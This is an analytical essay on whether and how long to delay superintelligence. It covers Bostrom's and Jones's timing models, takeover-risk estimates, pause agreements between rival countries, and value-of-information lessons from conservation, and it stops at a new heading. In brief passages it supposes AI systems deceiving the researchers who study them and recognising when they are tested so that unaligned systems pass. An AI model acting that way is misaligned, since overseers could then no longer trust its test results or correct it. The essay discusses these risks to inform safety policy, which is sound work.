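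AI could make a bigger difference than hiring. If it made the 500 researchers ten times as productive during the delay, a one-year delay would produce as much work as a ten-year delay would without it. This could be a reason to think long delays are unnecessary.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, disagrees in the tenth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* (2026). He agrees that human alignment researchers are too scarce and slow, and wants AIs to do much of the work. But he argues that the work still takes time, and that at each stage developers need enough time to make sure the next AIs they build won't destroy humanity. He says that people who admit this could require a delay but oppose one anyway are in effect saying "our plan is to die" in those circumstances.

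Carlsmith thinks a small reduction in risk could justify another year of delay. He assumes that 0.75 percent of people die each year and that causes other than AI carry a 0.1 percent yearly chance of existential catastrophe. Even if safe superintelligence eliminated both dangers, he thinks the extra year would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from misalignment by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He expects the first few years of delay to do this easily, because researchers would start with the easiest improvements, but he is less sure about later decades.

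Governments may also be able to enforce a pause for only a few years. Carlsmith cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rogue project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half. Algorithmic progress might be slower during a pause because fewer people would be working on it, or faster because of AI.

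Even if AIs do the research, people may limit how fast it can go. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* (2026) summarises a draft plan for a responsible company with a lead of 1 to 12 months. According to the plan, smarter AIs might not speed up safety research at all past a certain level of ability, because people would have to hold them back until they understood the results well enough to check them. If so, more computing power can't replace all of the time needed. The draft also describes an AI takeover as arguably the plan's most likely outcome, because the company would have so little time.

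Carlsmith supports delay, but he worries that an international regime strong enough to enforce it could concentrate power dangerously, or that democracies could lose their lead to authoritarian countries. He also objects to a single pause after which the race resumes unchanged. He would prefer standards that developers have to meet at each new level of capability, with some realistic way of meeting them. He thinks it would be a serious mistake for people worried about AI to give up technical research and campaign only for a ban.

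### Do researchers need stronger models?

The work done during a delay might also be worth less than the same work done without one. In 2023, when GPT-4 was OpenAI's best model, *AI pause will likely backfire* argued that a pause would damage alignment research. Researchers make progress by seeing a model misbehave, trying a correction and checking whether it worked. A pause would have left them testing their ideas on GPT-4 or weaker models, which the essay considered already quite well aligned.

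The essay's main evidence is that before GPT-3 came out in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study and spent much of their time on theory, little of which turned out to be useful. A pause might bring back those conditions, and plausible mistakes might become orthodoxy because nobody could test them.

This comparison is weaker than it looks because researchers before 2020 had no capable language models, whereas during a delay now they would have every model that companies have built so far. Commenters on the essay also doubted that alignment research needed larger models. The objection to a delay had more force in 2023. Amodei held a similar view then but had dropped it by September 2026, and incidents in 2026 gave researchers plenty of misbehaviour to study.

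If some failures appear only in systems more capable than today's, researchers may eventually learn all they can from current systems during a long delay. Another few thousand researcher-years would then add much less than the formula suggests, and researchers would have to wait for stronger models to make further progress.

How a delay ends also matters. If computer chips keep getting twice as good for the price every 2.5 years, they would be 16 times better after a ten-year pause, and companies could use them to build much stronger models almost at once. Researchers would have less time between generations of models, which could cancel part of what they gained from the pause. Carlsmith suggests that limits on computing power could tighten over time to offset better algorithms. They could also tighten to offset better chips, provided governments don't remove the limits all at once.

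Another response is to pause later. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* (2023) describes a "surgical pause", timed for when advanced models are available to experiment on. The draft plan in *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* is based on the similar idea that the later a company slows down, the more its AIs can speed up safety work and the more relevant the systems it can study. By default, the company would keep going until its AIs were capable enough to take over AI research and safety work, then use most of its lead to make them trustworthy. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the pause in *AI 2040* also comes late, in the mid-2030s, when AI already outperforms top experts.

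A company that waits to slow down may build something it can't control before it stops. The draft plan concludes that a company with a short lead should probably accept some of this danger to have more time later to make its AIs trustworthy. Slowing down earlier makes more sense if the lead is large enough to allow a later pause as well. The plan adds that if American companies have poor security and China progresses mainly by stealing their work, slowing down early loses almost none of the lead, because China slows down too.

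### How much is time and how much is political will?

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimated how much the risk of an AI takeover depends on how hard the world tries to prevent one. He put the risk at 7 percent under Plan A, which has strong international cooperation and about 10 years of lead time for safety work. In Plan B, the US government secures 1 to 3 years, and in Plan C, a leading company uses its own lead of 2 to 9 months. In Plan D, most of the company isn't interested, and a small team does what it can with limited computing power. He put the risk at 75 percent under Plan E, where almost no effort is made.

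These figures are one researcher's judgements, and the plans differ in much more than the amount of time, so ten years of delay don't account for the whole drop in risk from 75 to 7 percent. *The current bottleneck is political will* (2026), by the head of the think tank CeSIA, gives Greenblatt's estimate for Plan D as about 45 percent. Plan D can't involve much lead time, since even Plan C has only a few months. So about 30 of the 68 points come from having a few people who try, with hardly any delay.

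Time could account for at most about 38 percentage points, the difference between Plans D and A, and the true share is smaller because Plan A also involves real enforcement and far more investment in safety. Greenblatt has since raised his estimate for Plan A to about 19 percent, which would reduce the difference to 26 points. He doesn't appear to have divided that difference between time and political will. The AI Futures Project's illustrative fall from 75 to 40 percent likewise combines extra time with rules about how companies use that time.

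CeSIA's head thinks most of the reduction depends on political will, partly because governments need it to gain time and partly because companies aren't using the safety methods they already have. As evidence, he cites ratings by the organisation SaferAI, in which the best company scored 35 percent. A company that adopted every good practice found in the industry would have scored 59 percent. He also quotes the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who now thinks that about 40 fairly easy measures would probably deal with much of the misalignment problem, but has become far less confident that companies have the time to adopt them or are willing to.

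CeSIA does the kind of advocacy that the essay says deserves more money, as the essay acknowledges. A score for good practice also doesn't measure the chance of catastrophe, and the essay concedes that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence. But the ratings suggest that companies could reduce some of the risk without new research. If so, a rule requiring them to adopt existing methods could achieve that reduction without a long delay, and a long delay might not achieve any of it unless there were also such a rule.

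Each country's willingness to accept a long delay depends partly on what it expects its rival to do. Carlsmith thinks the common description of the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by rushing whatever its rival does, may be too gloomy. In his example, the chance of extinction is 50 percent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. If you expect the rival to rush, you have a reason to rush too. But if the rival is holding back, rushing raises the risk of extinction from 10 to 50 percent, and winning may not be worth that. A government that announces that its rival will never slow down may therefore help to make that true.

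## What waiting costs and how long a delay pays

Roughly 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that a safe superintelligence might cure. These deaths would continue during a delay, even if every country respected it. How long a delay should last depends on how those deaths compare with the danger that the extra research removes.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that, for people alive today, building superintelligence is like a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease. The operation could kill the patient at once, but without it the disease will eventually do so. The patient could wait for a better surgeon, but might die first. Bostrom thinks the comparison to Russian roulette is misleading because someone who refuses to play roulette is safe.

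### Now or never

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, he assumes, people have 40 years left on average. With it, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when:

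(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97 percent.

The threshold is so high because 1,400 years is 35 times as long as 40. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33 percent. Bostrom also considers people who value extra years less when they already expect to have many. Applying his middle estimate of that preference to this choice lowers the threshold only to about 93 percent.

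The threshold also applies only if waiting is impossible. A patient might accept a 90 percent risk of dying in surgery if the alternative were never having it, but would put it off for a year if that reduced the risk to 10 percent.

### How long to wait

Bostrom's next model allows waiting. People face a hazard of death, meaning a chance per year of dying given that they are still alive. It is 2.5 percent before a launch and about 0.07 percent after a successful one. Meanwhile, safety research reduces the risk of a catastrophic launch by the same proportion every year. The delay that gives people the longest life expectancy is:

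best delay = (1 / r) × ln(p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁))

Here p₀ is the risk of catastrophe if the launch happens today, r is the rate at which research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the hazards of death before and after a successful launch. If the result is negative, the best choice is to launch at once. The formula gives these delays, in years:

| Risk today | Research cuts risk by 1% a year | 5% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
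|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 0 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 14.3 | 18.0 | 13.8 | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| 95% | 31.4 | 21.3 | 15.5 | 4.8 | 2.0 |

In most rows, the longest delays are in the middle, where progress is slow enough that the work takes years but fast enough that each year's reduction in risk outweighs the deaths during that year. If research cuts the risk by 90 percent a year, little danger remains after two years, so there is no reason to wait longer. If it cuts a 50 percent risk by only 1 percent a year, a year of waiting lowers the risk by half a percentage point while 2.5 percent of people die, so even the first year of waiting does more harm than good.

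When the risk is 95 percent, even very slow research justifies a long wait, because a launch would almost certainly kill everyone and people have little to lose by waiting. But if research achieved nothing, the model would reduce to a choice between launching now and never launching, and launching now would be better at any risk below 97 percent.

Other assumptions change the best delay but not the overall pattern. If the risk is 50 percent and research cuts it by 10 percent a year, the best delay is 9.4 years. It rises to 11.3 years if people care 3 percent less about each successive year, because the distant centuries they might gain count for less. With the same discounting, it falls to 6.7 years if life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now.

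### When the research might not work

Bostrom's formula takes for granted that research will reduce the risk. A simpler, invented version shows what happens if it might not. It ignores how long people live after a launch and counts only their chance of living to see a safe one. The hazard of death is 2.5 percent a year, the risk of catastrophe is 50 percent today, and research reduces that risk at a rate of 0.2 a year. With a delay of t years, the chance is:

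e^(−0.025t) × (1 − 0.5 × e^(−0.2t))

The first part is the chance of surviving the wait, and the second is the chance that the launch goes well.

Launching today gives a 50 percent chance of a safe launch. At first, each year of research adds 10 percentage points to that chance, while deaths during the wait lower the chance of living to see a safe launch by only 1.25 points. The yearly gain shrinks as the risk of an unsafe launch falls, and after about 7.5 years it equals the loss from deaths. By then the risk is 11 percent, and the chance of living to see a safe launch is 74 percent.

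Now suppose research might be useless, in which case the risk stays at 50 percent however long people wait. Nobody finds out during the delay whether the research is working.

| Chance that research works | Best delay | Chance of living to a safe launch |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.5 years | 74% |
| 75% | 6.7 years | 66% |
| 50% | 5.5 years | 58% |
| 25% | 2.9 years | 52% |
| 12.5% or less | none | 50% |

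Halving the chance that research works shortens the best delay by only two years. The early years of research remove the most risk, so they are still worth waiting for when their expected benefit is halved. Only the last two years, which were barely worthwhile before, stop being worth the wait. The best delay falls to zero only when the chance that research works falls to one in eight, because the benefit of successful research is initially eight times the loss from waiting.

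Someone who thinks alignment research will probably fail has a reason to favor a shorter delay, but on these numbers they would have to be at least 87.5 percent sure of failure to rule out any delay.

The best delay differs from person to person, because some people are more likely to die while waiting. If research is certain to work, the best delay for someone with a 10 percent chance of dying each year is about two years. For a 20-year-old with a 0.1 percent chance, it is about 23 years. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch, so a government that gives priority to the worst off should favour a shorter delay.

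### Pausing once the system exists

Research probably won't progress at a constant rate. Like the advocates of a late pause, Bostrom expects it to speed up once developers can study the system they plan to launch and use it for research. He assumes moderate progress until then, very fast progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about a year, moderate progress again for several years, and very slow progress after that.

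The simplified version shows why this favours a short pause at the end. Waiting is worthwhile only while the risk is above m / (m + r), where m is the hazard of death and r is the rate at which research reduces the risk. Suppose the risk is 50 percent when the system is ready, and research then reduces it at a rate of 1 a year for one year and 0.05 a year afterwards. During the first year, waiting is worthwhile while the risk is above 2.4 percent. By the end of that year the risk has fallen to 18 percent, but research has slowed so much that waiting is worthwhile only above 33 percent, so the best pause lasts exactly one year.

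Bostrom's model gives pauses of a few months to a few years across a wide range of assumptions. If developers can also choose how fast to reach the final stage, hurrying is often best because the period of fast safety progress then begins sooner. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In another version of the model, developers test the system as they go and use the results to decide when to launch it.

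This advice depends on developers stopping when the system is ready. A company that has hurried to get there may have rivals close behind, and Bostrom estimates that the current leader is a few months ahead. The advice also assumes that people can safely study a system that might be trying to deceive them. If they can't, the period of fast progress may never come, and hurrying towards it would only use up time for research on safer systems.

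### Risking extinction to get richer

Almost all the benefit in Bostrom's models comes from longer lives. The economist Charles Jones also considers money. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10 percent a year, but each year of using it carries a 1 percent chance of human extinction. He chose the 1 percent purely as an illustration.

The best choice depends on how quickly extra money stops making people better off. Jones estimates that Americans value a year of life at about six times their annual consumption. The ratio rises as they get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and less to gain from further income. They should stop using the AI when the ratio reaches 10, the growth rate divided by the yearly risk.

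If using the AI carries a 1 percent risk of extinction each year, and every doubling of income adds the same amount to people's wellbeing, people should use it for 40 years. They would become 55 times richer and accept a one in three chance of extinction. If extra income loses its value faster, at a rate economists consider more realistic, they should stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57 percent richer and have taken a 4 percent risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, they should never start in either case.

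In a second model, people face the whole risk at once, when they adopt the AI. With the more realistic preferences, they should accept a risk of up to 4.9 percent for 10 percent growth. Even infinite wealth would justify a risk of only 7.1 percent, because there is a limit to how much better off money can make them. But if AI also halves the death rate, so that people live for 200 years instead of 100, the acceptable risk rises to 29 percent. Longer lives directly offset the risk of dying, and extra years lose value more slowly than extra money does.

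Someone who expects AI to bring wealth but no great advance in medicine should therefore be far more cautious than Bostrom's numbers imply. Jones acknowledges that his models leave out the option of delaying AI until it is safer. Houlden (2024) extends *The AI Dilemma* by adding that option and economic growth from sources other than AI. This growth weakens the case for accepting a high risk, because people would get richer even without AI.

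Jones also asked whose preferences will decide. He told SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, that the entrepreneurs who design AI may be more willing to gamble than the average person. A delay that seems too long to them might be about right for everyone else.

### Would people accept these odds?

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström thinks most people would be appalled by Bostrom's gamble. He doubts they would accept even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and he is shocked that Bostrom never mentions consent.

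Häggström also complains that Bostrom considers only people alive today, although much of Bostrom's earlier work was about the vast number who might live in the future. Bostrom acknowledges that he has left future people for later work. Häggström thinks this lets Bostrom encourage a race to superintelligence while denying that he recommends one.

Bostrom has replied that he doesn't endorse this way of valuing the future all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that it is normal for philosophers to work out what each part implies. He adds that governments rarely give much weight to people who might live thousands of years from now, and often care little about foreigners alive today. According to the paper, its analysis doesn't support any particular policy on its own.

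That is a fair defence of the paper as philosophy. But people alive today also care about what happens after they die, so even a calculation limited to their interests should include this. Bostrom does consider people's love for their children and grandchildren, which favours waiting longer. He thinks their love for their parents and grandparents, which favours hurrying, may roughly cancel it out. This doesn't cover a wish for humanity to continue, which has no obvious counterpart in favour of hurrying.

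Even a modest wish to protect later generations allows a much longer delay. Suppose people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make the future safer for those generations. In Bostrom's timing model, if the risk starts at 50 percent and research cuts it by a tenth each year, they could wait almost 20 years instead of 9.4. The risk at launch would then be 6 percent instead of 19 percent.

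Another objection starts from Bostrom's statement that the model's probability of extinction could also stand for the expected share of people who die. Killing 97 percent of humanity at random would then be just about acceptable if the survivors lived another 1,400 years, since average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42. Few people would accept this, which suggests that average life expectancy is a poor guide to large gambles with other people's lives.

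Critics have also pointed out that superintelligence may not be the only way to live much longer, and that some outcomes might be worse than death. Bostrom considers what would happen if medicine improved without superintelligence, but doesn't estimate how likely that is. If people became confident that the rate of ageing would fall by 90 percent within five years, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years, because their risk of dying over that time would be no higher than their current risk over 10 years.

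### If future people count

If the main concern is whether humanity has a future, individual deaths during a delay matter much less, because new generations replace the people who die. The main danger of waiting is then that a war, a pandemic or something else destroys humanity before superintelligence can help prevent it. Under an earlier timing model that Bostrom cites, people should wait as long as research increases the chance of a safe launch each year by a proportion larger than that year's background risk of extinction.

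If this background risk is 0.1 percent a year and everything else in the simplified example stays the same, the best delay rises from 7.5 years to 23, and the risk at launch falls from 11 percent to 0.5 percent. Doubt about the research also matters much less. Even with only a 50 percent chance that the research works, the best delay is 21 years. Launching at once is best only if that chance is 0.5 percent or lower, compared with 12.5 percent when only people alive today count.

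The exact figure of 23 years isn't reliable, because it assumes that research keeps reducing the risk at the same rate for two decades. But the comparison helps explain why people who agree about the facts can disagree about delay. If two people both think research has a 5 percent chance of working, the one who puts people alive today first should launch at once, while the one who puts humanity's future first should wait for years.

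Caring more about the future can make people more or less cautious. In one version of his model, Jones gives future generations much more weight. If AI brings infinite wealth but no improvement in medicine, this change lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 percent to 3.1 percent. If AI also halves the death rate, it raises the acceptable risk from 30 percent to 91 percent, because every future generation would live longer too.

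This result depends on having to choose between adopting AI now and never adopting it. If people can wait, future generations can have both longer lives and a lower risk of extinction. They lose very little from a ten-year delay compared with the centuries that follow.

### Is the usual case for delay utilitarian?

People often defend delay by appealing to total wellbeing. They argue that extinction would destroy everything valuable the future might contain, whereas a delay would only postpone it slightly, so even a small reduction in extinction risk is worth a long wait.

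Some critics reply that this argument holds for an asteroid but not necessarily for AI. An asteroid strike might leave nobody alive, but after a takeover there would still be AIs, which might build a huge civilisation of their own. A strict utilitarian gives equal weight to equal wellbeing, whoever has it. If the AIs had lives as good as ours, their takeover would be terrible for the people it killed but might not reduce the total value of the future. On this view, the usual argument for delay depends on favouring humans over other species, which utilitarians aren't supposed to do.

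The critics are right that the argument needs another premise. Its defenders could say that AIs might not be conscious, or might fill the universe with things that have no value. They could also give up the claim to be strict utilitarians and say that they care about humanity. None of this is settled, and an AI civilisation could in principle be better than a human one.

But a strict utilitarian can favour delay even if they think an AI civilisation would have value. In the example with a background risk of 0.1 percent a year, the best delay is 23 years if an AI civilisation would be worthless, just under 20 if it would be worth half as much as a human future, and still more than 11 if it would be worth 90 percent as much. A strict utilitarian should launch at once only if they expect it to be worth at least about 99 percent as much, because even a small difference in value outweighs the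 loss from waiting when the future is very long.

In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that democratic governments can't base policy on the value of the far future, because that would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

Jones (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* by calculating how much of the economy should go to reducing the risk from AI, giving no value to future generations. The US government values a life at about 10 million dollars when it decides on safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth 100,000 dollars per person, which is more than the country produces per person in a year.

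In his main example, AI carries a 1 percent risk of extinction over a decade. Half of that risk can be removed, and spending a whole year's national output would remove half of the removable part. The best choice is to spend 15.8 percent of output every year for ten years. Spending at least 1 percent is worthwhile in most of the cases he considers.

Like delay, doubt about how much of the risk can be removed lowers the best amount to spend on safety, but doesn't immediately reduce it to zero. If only a fifth of the risk is removable, the best amount is still more than 5 percent of output. His equation implies that it falls to zero when less than about 12 percent is removable. These results are about money and don't directly justify a delay, but they suggest that people alive today have good reason to pay a lot for safety.

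### How a delay can go wrong

So far, we have considered only two ways a delay could go wrong. People could die from other causes, and the research could achieve nothing. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways that a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Some would defeat the purpose of the pause. Companies might move their work to countries with weaker rules, or governments might carry on in secret. If the rules exempted national security, AI development might shift to the armed forces, with less public oversight and more interest in weapons.

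A pause that comes too early could also do harm. If nothing bad happened, people might decide the warnings had been wrong and refuse to pause later, when it mattered more. Some critics of the paper think this was a reasonable worry in 2023 but is much less convincing in 2026, when models are far more capable.

Bostrom also worries about the better chips and algorithms that would accumulate during a pause. In the extreme case, the pause would last until people could run dangerous models on ordinary home computers, and no government could then control who built them.

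A temporary pause could also become permanent. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who has decided to get into cold water but keeps putting it off for another minute. Each time the launch date arrived, the people in charge might prefer to wait a little longer, and this might be sensible by their own standards if the decision always belonged to people healthy enough to wait. Pessimists about alignment would worry about this much less than Bostrom does, since they think a launch would probably kill everyone.

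The form of the pause affects which of these dangers is most serious. A leading company can pause and use up its lead without new government powers, and its pause ends automatically when a rival catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, but it is more likely to become bureaucratic, militarised or permanent. A worldwide ban would leave fewer places to escape it, but enforcing it might require a dangerous amount of central power. Bostrom sees more promise in a limited agreement between the United States and China to suspend large training runs for a fixed time, perhaps with inspectors.

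The simplified example can include these dangers as an extra hazard, a chance that each year of delay ruins everything, for instance because a reckless rival launches first or the pause becomes permanent. This has the same effect on the calculation as a higher death rate. An extra hazard of 2.5 percent a year shortens the best delay for people alive today from 7.5 years to 4.6, and one of 5 percent shortens it to three years. Launching at once becomes best only when the extra hazard reaches 17.5 percent a year.

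The possibility that a delay will fail matters even more to people who want a long one for the sake of future generations. Their ideal delay of 23 years depended on a yearly hazard of only 0.1 percent. With an extra hazard of 2.5 percent, their ideal delay falls to 7.3 years, compared with 4.6 for people who care only about those alive today. The gap between the groups shrinks from more than 15 years to less than three. At that point, making a delay safer to carry out may do more good than settling how much future people count.

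### What rivals do to the timing

Competition can end a delay too early. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two rivals deciding when the prize for deploying advanced AI is large enough to justify the cost. If the winner takes everything, each rival deploys as soon as the prize, multiplied by the chance that the system is safe, covers its own cost. Together, they would do better to wait until that amount also covers the expected damage to both.

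Suppose, using invented numbers, that deployment costs 10, the system has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would cost each rival 100. Each rival will deploy once the prize reaches 12.5, but deployment is worthwhile for the two together only once the prize reaches 62.5. This gap grows as the cost of a catastrophe rises.

Fear of catastrophe can also give a country reason to pause. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models how a country's best policy depends on the risk and on the capability gap with its rival. Once the risk passes a threshold, pausing is in the country's own interest. The threshold differs between the two countries, so one may want to pause when the other doesn't.

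*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) estimates how long a leading country could pause when a follower is six months behind. At first, the follower gets about 81 percent of its progress by copying the leader. If the leader stops, there is less and less left to copy, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. The leader can pause alone for up to a year without losing its lead.

In the model, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race. It falls to 29 percent if the leader pauses for a year and puts the effort into safety research, to 27 percent if both pause for a year, and to 7 percent if both pause for two years.

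These gains depend on two generous assumptions. One is about safety productivity, which is how much a given amount of research lowers the hazard of catastrophe. The assumption is that a year of research at the normal pace reduces the later hazard by about 64 percent. Gan derived this figure from the AI Futures Project's judgements, not from measurements. If alignment is much less tractable than the figure implies, a pause achieves much less.

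The other assumption is that whichever country finishes first can end the danger from its rival. If the follower's project continues anyway, the chance of catastrophe is 99 percent with a race, 94 percent with a one-year pause by the leader, and 79 percent with a two-year pause by both.

### Why agreements get harder to keep

A pause by both countries can last longer than a pause by one, but only if each can detect and respond to cheating in time. Doing so gets harder as the pause goes on because both countries keep accumulating computing power, which Gan assumes doubles every six months. If the follower secretly resumed work at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. After a year of pausing it would need only 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, even though the gap in capability hadn't changed.

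Inspections can deter cheating even if they would probably miss it. With Gan's illustrative values, each country gets 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 1 if the other country catches it and the race resumes. A 32 percent chance of being caught in time therefore makes cheating no better than complying. But a country that cheated anyway would have a 68 percent chance of succeeding, which may be far too high for the other country to accept.

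As the time available to respond shrinks, inspections have to become more intensive to keep the same chance of catching a cheat. Eventually they cost more than the agreement is worth to one of the countries. In Gan's main example, this happens after 18.9 months. The agreement can last at least 31.8 months of a planned three-year pause if inspections cost half as much, but it can't start if they cost twice as much.

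Countries that are more evenly matched have even less time. A follower that was still six months behind but had as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, which is too fast for any agreement at the original inspection cost. If an agreement also commits the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, cooperation becomes safer and therefore more valuable to both, and the limit on how long the agreement lasts rises from 18.9 months to 25.5.

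Gan's dates are illustrative, because nobody knows how much governments value winning the race or what reliable inspections would cost. But a limit of about a year and a half would be a serious problem for Plan A, in which the pause lasts five years. If computing power doubled every three months instead of every six, the limit would fall from 18.9 months to 10.9. A long pause may therefore need limits on new chips as well as on training, or inspection costs that fall faster than secret projects become easier.

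## The value of finding out before deciding

Most of the delays compared so far end on schedule, whatever researchers have learned by then. In the invented example with three cases, the government delays and then builds even if alignment is still unsolved. It could instead wait to see whether researchers succeed, and build only if they do.

This changes the outcome only in the infeasible case, where the government now never builds advanced AI. Never building it is worth 20, while a catastrophe after a delay is worth 2. The plan's expected value is 0.40 × 95 + 0.25 × 95 + 0.35 × 20 = 68.75, which is 6.30 more than delaying and then building regardless.

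If delay reduces the value of a good outcome to only 60, the freedom not to build raises the value of delaying from 39.7 to 46. Building now is worth 40, so delay is the better choice again. Because the two plans were only 0.3 apart without that freedom, even a 5 percent chance that the government would really refuse to build an unaligned system is enough to reverse the decision.

### Knowing from the start

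Suppose an infallible adviser could tell the government today which case is true. The government could then make the best choice for that case.

| Case | Probability | Best choice | Value if delay is cheap | Value if delay is expensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40% | Build now | 100 | 100 |
| Delay-dependent | 25% | Delay, then build | 95 | 60 |
| Infeasible | 35% | Never build | 20 | 20 |
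| **Expected value with the adviser** | | | **70.75** | **62** |
| **Best plan without learning** | | | **62.45** | **40** |
| **Gain from the adviser** | | | **8.30** | **22** |

The gain is the expected value of perfect information, which Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out in their 1961 textbook on decision theory:

EVPI = E[max U(a, s)] − max E[U(a, s)]

U(a, s) is the value of taking action a when s is true. E is the average over the possible values of s, weighted by probability, and max picks the best action. In the first term the government learns the truth and then chooses, while in the second it has to choose a single action to cover every possibility.

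If a delay causes only a small loss, the government can get 6.30 of the 8.30 points without an adviser by waiting to see whether researchers succeed. It misses only the 2 points lost on average to an unnecessary delay. If a delay causes a large loss, information is worth far more because mistakes do more damage, but waiting captures only 6 of the 22 points because the government bears the full loss from the delay before it gets its answer.

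No real adviser is infallible, but calculating the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is still useful. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* describes EVPI as an upper bound on the gain from any new information. A study that costs more than the EVPI is therefore not worth funding, however well it is designed.

### A test can be informative and still worthless

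Real studies give imperfect evidence. If x is the result of a study, the expected value of sample information is:

EVSI = E[max E[U(a, s) | x]] − max E[U(a, s)]

The decision-maker now chooses after seeing x, using probabilities updated on x, and the outer average covers every possible result of the study. If no result would change the best action, the two terms are equal and the study has no value.

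Suppose the government tests for alignment at the end of a delay that sacrifices little value. The test never passes an unaligned system, but it wrongly fails 10 percent of aligned ones. Building only after a pass is then worth 63.9, so the test adds about 1.4 to the value of delaying. If the test wrongly fails 15 percent, building only after a pass is worth only 61.4, less than ignoring the test. A fail still cuts the chance that researchers have solved alignment from 65 percent to 22 percent, but the government should build even then, so it gains nothing from the test.

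Valuing a world without advanced AI at only 20 makes building worthwhile whenever the chance of alignment is above about 19 percent, so it favors building even with a 78 percent chance of catastrophe. If that world is worth 60, the chance of alignment has to be at least 62 percent, and the same test adds almost 17 points. So two people who agree about how reliable a test is can disagree about whether it's worth running if one values a world without superintelligence much more than the other does.

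A test that unaligned systems always pass is worthless too, so it matters a lot that models may recognise when someone is testing them.

### Which uncertainty matters?

In 2001 conservationists began releasing captive-bred whooping cranes in Wisconsin, training many of them to migrate by following ultralight aircraft. The adults survived well but kept abandoning their nests. By spring 2009, 41 nests with eggs had produced one chick that lived long enough to fly, and the cause of the abandonment was still unknown.

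In *Which uncertainty?* (2011), Runge, Converse and Lyons asked experts for possible explanations and got 34. The experts kept the eight most plausible, gave each a probability, and predicted how well seven strategies would work under each one. A score from 0 to 1 combined breeding success (about 60 percent of the weight) with survival, body condition and the number of breeding pairs.

Without further research, the best strategy was to restore meadows to give the birds more food, which had an expected score of 0.590. If managers could learn the true cause before choosing, the expected score would rise to 0.707, a 20 percent improvement.

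Finding out whether biting black flies were driving the birds off their nests accounted for 54 percent of that gain, and finding out whether people were disturbing the birds accounted for another 32 percent. The second most likely explanation was a shortage of food at the refuge, but testing it added almost nothing because managers would restore the meadows either way.

Restoring meadows was also a poor experiment. Managers would learn more by killing the flies if they could measure the results precisely, and otherwise by no longer collecting eggs from nests that looked abandoned. So it might make sense to start with a strategy that seems second best, learn from it, and then switch.

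All these numbers come from expert judgement, and some are odd. For example, the experts predicted that if black flies were to blame, leaving the eggs alone would help more than killing the flies. Runge and colleagues suspected this prediction might be a mistake. Knowing which question matters also doesn't guarantee an answer. *Prioritizing uncertainties to improve management of a reintroduction program* (2020) reports that substantial uncertainty remained in 2015 about why the cranes were failing to breed.

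The same method shows which question about alignment is most worth answering before a delay. For a government that will learn nothing else, if delay has a small downside, learning whether alignment is infeasible is worth 6.3 points and learning whether it is easy is worth 2. If delay has a large downside, learning whether alignment is infeasible is worth 7 points and learning whether it is easy is worth 15.7. People arguing about a long delay with a large downside spend a lot of time on whether alignment is hopeless, but on these numbers they should spend more of that time on whether researchers would succeed without the delay.

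### Studying while the damage continues

Information takes time to collect, and the problem may get worse in the meantime. Grantham, Wilson and colleagues (2009), in *Delaying conservation actions for improved knowledge*, tested how long conservationists should survey a region before protecting any of it. They used a database of proteas (South African flowering plants) that had taken a decade to compile. In their 20-year simulations, conservationists started with no data and learned more each year, while development kept destroying habitat.

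Surveying for more than two years rarely improved results. When a survey delayed action too long, conservationists could sometimes have done better by skipping it and using an existing habitat map.

The best time to act depends on how fast the damage is happening. The Wildlife Society's *When learning ends and action begins* reports research on koalas and northern abalone, a sea snail, which found that less time should go to learning when habitat is disappearing quickly. But *Waiting can be an optimal conservation strategy, even in a crisis discipline* describes two regions, in South Australia and Paraguay, where the best plan for saving forest birds included substantial delays. During a delay, the unspent money can earn interest, and managers can learn more and build capacity. In both regions, waiting achieved more for the birds, and sooner, than spending everything at the start.

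Both sides of the AI debate can cite these results, because "we need more research first" can be an argument for or against a delay, depending on whether development continues during the research. If a government imposes a delay and then studies alignment, development stops before the research starts, at least where the government's rules apply. If it waits for better evidence before deciding whether to impose a delay, companies keep building in the meantime, and it is in the same position as the conservationists in the protea simulations.

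### Trials that postpone a treatment

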